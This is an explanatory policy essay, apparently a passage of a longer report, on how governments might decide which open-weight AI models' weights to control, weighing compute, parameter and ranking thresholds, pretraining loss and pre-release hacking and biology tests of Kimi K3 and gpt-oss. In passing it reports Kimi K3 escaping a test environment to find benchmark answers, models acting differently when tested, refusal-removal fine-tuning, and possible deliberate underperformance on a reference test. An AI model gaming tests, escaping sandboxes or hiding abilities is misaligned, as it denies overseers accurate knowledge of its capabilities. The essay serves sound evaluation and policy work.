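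An agency could recalculate its threshold every year. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the highest scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. That is closer to what a regulator needs than the average score, and the method gives nearly the same answer with about a fifth of the testing. But each time the agency lowered the threshold, it would cover more harmless models. Training compute for the largest models is also growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year even as increasingly capable models fall below it.

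### Distillation

Distillation gives a small model some of a larger one's ability with little training compute. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Developers usually count only the operations used to train the small model. BIS's rule would have corrected for this omission only in some cases.

Epoch AI suggests that distillation may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. It also notes that distillation doesn't take a developer beyond the best model it can learn from. A compute threshold might therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss imitations trained with less compute. That is a serious flaw in a control on open weights, because one openly released imitation is enough to make the ability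 public.

### Reinforcement learning and extra computation at use

After pretraining on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on this later training and started from a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

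Users can also improve a trained model's results by running it for longer on each problem or having it make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches any obligation to this computation. It lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: using a lot of this computation, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

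Adding the computation used to run a model to the count wouldn't solve the problem. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. If it writes ten million tokens while working on one hard task, it uses 2 × 10^18 operations, which is one fifty-millionth of 10^26. That would barely change the total but could determine whether the model succeeds. With open weights, the person who downloads the model decides how much computation to use, and the developer may never find out.

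### Small models for biology

A model that works only with DNA or proteins can be useful to biologists without being large. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released Evo 2 with open weights in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula therefore gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 2 percent of the threshold. Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

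Those viruses don't infect people, and Arc excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. The result shows that a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations can do something remarkable in biology. It doesn't show that such a model would help a novice, because the researchers were experts with a good laboratory. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already addressed this problem with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but BIS did not include one in 4E091.

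A separate threshold requires officials to know in advance which fields are dangerous. Biology is an obvious choice, but a small model that was unusually good at something officials had not listed would still not be covered.

### Parameter count and leaderboard rank

China's draft also restricts models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Parameter count is even easier to check than compute, because anyone with the file can count the weights. It also roughly indicates how much hardware a user needs. But it does not measure how long or how well the developer trained the model, and GPT-5 shows that a smaller model can be much better than a larger one.

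A developer could easily stay just under 2 trillion weights. It could train a model with 1.9 trillion weights for longer, probably losing very little capability. If it had already trained a larger model, it could remove the least useful weights or distill the model into a smaller one.

The draft's other test, a place in the global top ten, measures results, so it reflects better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning, which the other two tests mostly miss. But rank only compares a model with other models and doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If the top ten models can all help someone make a pandemic virus, the eleventh probably can too.

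Ranks near the cutoff are also close to arbitrary. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of frontier progress. The order also depends on the subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A specialized model like Evo 2 wouldn't appear on a general leaderboard.

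The rank test is probably the easiest of the three to avoid. A company could wait a few weeks for its rivals' next releases, or publish a version with little reinforcement learning and let users do the rest of the training. It could also submit its model for testing with settings that limit the length of its reasoning. If the ranking counted each version separately, one laboratory could take several of the ten places and push its competitors' models out of the controlled group.

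### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes any reinforcement learning. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. The proposal concerns the pace of development rather than exports, but a licensing agency could use the same measure.

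Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who considers loss a much better measure of capability than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

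Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also give laboratories a reason to rely even more on reinforcement learning.

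Comparing laboratories by loss is difficult too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research showing that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as they were pretrained on the same data, but competing companies use different data. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own private code, so no outsider can repeat the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that companies could also game the measurement. It notes that a very capable model could avoid the letter Z, which would make it predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it is.

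### Predicting specific abilities from scale

All these proxies would be more useful if researchers could use them to predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers can predict loss well. In 2023, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success on a set of programming problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

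Broad measures of capability are also fairly predictable. For two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compared training compute with the length of the tasks each model could complete, and found a nearly straight-line relationship on logarithmic scales in both. But Ho and colleagues calculate that extending the general trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, because reasoning models were about to arrive. These models use reinforcement learning and extra computation when they run, which pretraining compute doesn't include.

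A model's particular abilities are much harder to predict from its training compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reexamined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse as models grew, or stayed flat and then suddenly jumped. Researchers call abilities that appear in such a jump "emergent."

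Some of these jumps come from how researchers score their tests. Suppose an attack on a network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's chance of completing each step rises steadily from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3 to 11 to 35 percent. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see almost nothing and then a sudden new ability, while one who scored each step would have seen the steady improvement leading up to it. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that better scoring removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

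Performance on easier, related tasks can also give some warning. The survey on emergent abilities describes research that used it to predict which skills would appear in larger models, and concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. To use this method, officials must start with a particular ability, find tasks that resemble it, and have scores from several smaller models. They could do that for breaking into networks, for which many such tests exist, but not for an ability that nobody has thought of.

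## What testing before release can and cannot show

Once a model exists, officials no longer have to guess its abilities from its size or training compute, because testers can give it tasks and count how many it completes. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks of that kind, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because somebody else may still get the same weights to succeed.

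### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Suppose testers try three elicitation methods on a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 20, 32 and 40 percent of the tasks. Its capability is at least 40 percent, because any user could copy the best method. A fourth method might raise that figure but can't lower it. Testers have a few weeks to find good methods, while people who download the weights can keep looking for years.

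Testers' budgets also limit what they find. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task in its July 2026 estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. An attacker can use more tokens or try again. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Retrying works well for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but less well on a live network, where failures may alert the defenders.

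A score can also be too high. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. A test may be easier than a real attack. A score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do in the test, provided it didn't cheat, and is weaker evidence of how much damage it could do outside. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so they may behave differently than they would for a user.

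### Missing abilities and hidden ones

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or may have it and not show it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give an example from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The model scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, partly to stop the refusals, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

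Other failures are harder to interpret. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, an attacker might solve it with software that keeps notes and divides up the work. If the model lacked the skill, the attacker would probably have to train it further.

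With enough training, people can add abilities that were never in the weights. If a model can perform a task after training on a few dozen examples, it had probably already learned most of what it needed, but if the training costs millions of dollars, much of the ability is probably new. For open weights, it is therefore useful to ask how much it would cost to bring out or add an ability, and whether anyone dangerous would pay that much.

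### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testers, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before its weights were due to be released. The assessment relied mainly on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to making it run any instructions the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The other test, "The Last Ones," is the 32-step simulated attack on about 20 machines that AISI also used for GLM-5.2.

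The institutes did not name the leading American models in their comparison. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives those models' average score on the first test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
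| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly behind the best closed models and ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open model. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts shows that K3 can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

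The institutes also gave each model an overall cyber score. K3's came from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas. K3's score therefore had a wider margin of error, and it measured skill at writing exploits more than hacking ability in general.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out another limitation, which is that the institutes disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is the right way to measure how far K3 trailed the frontier, but it understates what K3's release would add for a criminal, who could get the American models only with their safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

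### Could the results have supported a classification?

If Moonshot had been an American company and BIS could require a license to post weights, BIS would have had four days between the report and the promised release. It could have sent a letter in that time, as it did within three days of Fable's launch, but the report would have supported some legal findings much better than others.

K3 would have met a legal threshold covering any model that could take over a simulated company network even once. It would also have met one covering releases that advance the abilities of open models, at least on the two benchmarks. It seemed to fall well short of a threshold covering only models that matched the best closed ones. That last finding would have been the weakest, because it depended on K3 failing, and the testers had tried only a few methods for a few days.

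No law specified which of these tests officials should use, and Özcan and colleagues had found in 2025 that the industry had no common standard either.

The institutes also had to test K3 through Moonshot's hosted service, so they couldn't fine-tune it as an attacker would. AISI planned more tests once the weights were public, but the results would come too late to inform a decision about whether to publish the weights. Thorough testing takes time even with the weights. CAISI published its full assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's weights came out. The assessment ran to 21 pages, and CAISI still said only that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release.

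The July results could reasonably have justified holding K3 back for more testing, but they were too limited to justify a lasting control or to declare the model safe. Moonshot then released the weights under a custom license, TechInformed reports.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers can test their own weights before anyone else has them, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says an assessment of an open model should include what attackers could feasibly turn it into.

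Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They started with the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion weights, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering dangerous requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero without hurting the model's general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

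The biology version learned to research questions with a web browser. Its training also included finding errors that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory procedures. The hacking version practiced on 264 puzzles from security competitions, using a command line and common attack tools. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

Training helped a good deal in biology, but the model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's open model R1 by three to five points.

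In cybersecurity, training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these areas. The company concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and it published the weights.

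This is much better evidence about an open release than a test of the model as shipped, because the researchers tried what an attacker would try. But they acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's ability. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the hard steps of an attack.

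The study also compared its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rival open models without fine-tuning those models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The study could only simulate an attacker using 2025 methods. Someone who downloaded the weights can now use better training methods, or train the model on answers from a stronger one.

OpenAI's method is hard for outsiders to repeat because it used the company's own reinforcement-learning software, which is among the best. A government laboratory with weaker software might draw out less of the model's ability and set the lower bound too low. The developer is often the most capable tester, but it also gains the most from a reassuring result.

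### How much a model can gain after release

In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, only three months after K3's launch.

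In Moonshot's test, described by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. Moonshot counted a success if the model achieved arbitrary code execution within three attempts. K3 had succeeded on none of the 41 browser flaws in the institutes' test, but it succeeded on a third of the flaws in Moonshot's. Browser flaws may be harder to exploit, and the hints probably helped, but an official who had concluded in July that K3 couldn't write a complete exploit would have been wrong.

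A headline in The Decoder suggested in July that distillation might explain K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible if K3 learned partly from closed models that refuse to write exploits, because it would have seen few examples. Whatever the cause, more training largely removed the weakness.

On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, one of the two models in Commerce's June order, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, that AISI didn't have to modify it, and that each successful attack cost about $42. The weights had been available to download for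 five weeks when AISI published its results.

Moonshot had its own training data and software, so few outsiders could have made the same improvement to K3. But a rival laboratory with enough chips could have tried, because K3's weights were public. The gain was also far larger than any cybersecurity gain OpenAI achieved with gpt-oss. OpenAI had already trained its model heavily for long tasks, while K3 evidently had more room to improve. Two models with the same score today can differ greatly in how much further training would improve them, and the score doesn't show which would improve more.

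### Keeping an ability out of the weights

If a model never learns a dangerous ability, users can't reveal it by removing the safeguards, so developers sometimes filter the training data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says it did this for K3.1 Pro because it does not want its open weights to extend the overall frontier of cyber capability.

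Moonshot traced the model's hacking skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. This doubled the failure rate on the exploit tasks, but the released model still solved 81 percent of them, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. Much of the skill must have come from learning to program well, which a developer can't filter out of a coding model.

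OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had not had its biology data halved. This is weak evidence about the effect of filtering, because the models differed in other ways and a halved dataset still contains plenty to learn from. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper that Wallace and colleagues cite, argues that filtering can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering.

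Filtering training data probably works better for specialized facts than for general skills. Even then, a user can give the model the missing papers or connect it to a search engine. Regulators should therefore credit developers for the reduction in capability measured in tests rather than the amount of data removed.

### What a capability-based entry would need

A control entry based on capability would have to give companies instructions they could follow, starting with a specific task. "Advanced cyber capability" is too vague. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute when the task is finding flaws but not when it is breaking into a network unaided.

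Testing before release would also need to compare the new model with a baseline model that people can already download, since a control accomplishes little if the two are equally good. Testers should fine-tune both models in the same way. Otherwise the new model will look like a bigger advance than it is.

The elicitation budget sets how hard testers must try before they can report that the model failed. It should cover money, tokens, tools and the number of attempts. Without it, a company could pass by testing its model badly.

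Because users will keep improving the model, the entry also needs a margin for later gains. The margin is easier to apply to odds than to percentages, which can't go above 100. K3's odds of success on Moonshot's test were 1 to 2, and K3.1 Pro's were about 4.3 to 1, roughly 8.5 times as high. If officials expect a gain of that size and want to control models that could eventually succeed half the time, they should set the limit at odds of 1 to 8.5, or about a 10 percent success rate. This figure comes from one model on one company's test, so it is only a starting point. A margin based on gpt-oss's cybersecurity results would be close to zero.

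The tester has to be independent of the developer but needs access to the developer's weights, and probably its training software too. The entry also needs a review date, because test findings can go out of date within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. By July, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, and by December AISI was reporting results on harder networks.

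### An illustrative entry

The author wrote the following draft, which does not come from any government or company. It assumes that BIS has narrowed the published exclusion so that the entry can cover a first public release.

The entry "Weights of AI models capable of autonomous network intrusion" controls a model's unpublished weights if the model, starting with access to one machine, takes over a reference company network of about 20 machines without human help in at least 20 of 200 attempts. This 10 percent threshold allows for later improvement to about 50 percent. The entry does not control the weights if a model that the public can already download succeeds at least as often in the same test. Before the attempts, the tester must remove the model's refusals and spend $1 million on further training and tools, and each attempt may use 100 million tokens. The tester must be a government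 institute or licensed laboratory with no financial interest in the result, and the developer must supply the weights and necessary training software 60 days before release. The entry expires after 12 months unless BIS renews it, and BIS must reconsider the network and the threshold after six months.

The draft calls for 200 attempts because the institutes learned so little about K3 from ten. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would almost never reach 20 successes in 200 attempts, and one with a rate of 20 percent almost always would. At the prices AISI reported in July, the attempts would cost from about $240 to $17,000, depending on the model, which is trivial next to the training budget. Models with true rates very close to 10 percent could still fall on either side of the limit. K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts before any fine-tuning, might have been one of them, though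 a million dollars of training would probably have put it over. Based on OpenAI's results, gpt-oss would not have been restricted.

The entry would sometimes be too strict. A model that reached 12 percent and never improved would still need a license. If the reference network has no active defenders, some models will pass the test even though they would be caught quickly in a real company. The entry would also control tools that are useful to defenders, since a security firm testing a client's network wants a model that can do this task. Officials could still grant licenses in such cases, but a license for public release would make the model available to criminals as well as to the security firm.

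The entry would also miss dangerous models. A model that scored 8 percent would not be controlled, but if its odds of success then rose about 19-fold, as those of Moonshot's unfiltered version did, it would succeed 62 percent of the time. The task requires the model to work alone, so one that could get a skilled criminal through 28 of 32 steps but always needed help with the other four would score zero. A foreign government could spend far more than $1 million on training. The entry also doesn't cover biology, so a model that could help make a virus but was poor at hacking would need a separate entry.

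Developers could also exploit the entry by publishing a model with little reinforcement learning and leaving the rest to users, as with China's ranking test. A larger elicitation budget would catch more of these models but make the test slower and more expensive for everyone else. A developer that knew the reference network could also train its model to fail on that network. BIS could keep the actual network secret and publish a similar one for practice. Companies would then know roughly what the test required, but they would not know for certain whether a model near the limit needed a license until the tester had finished.
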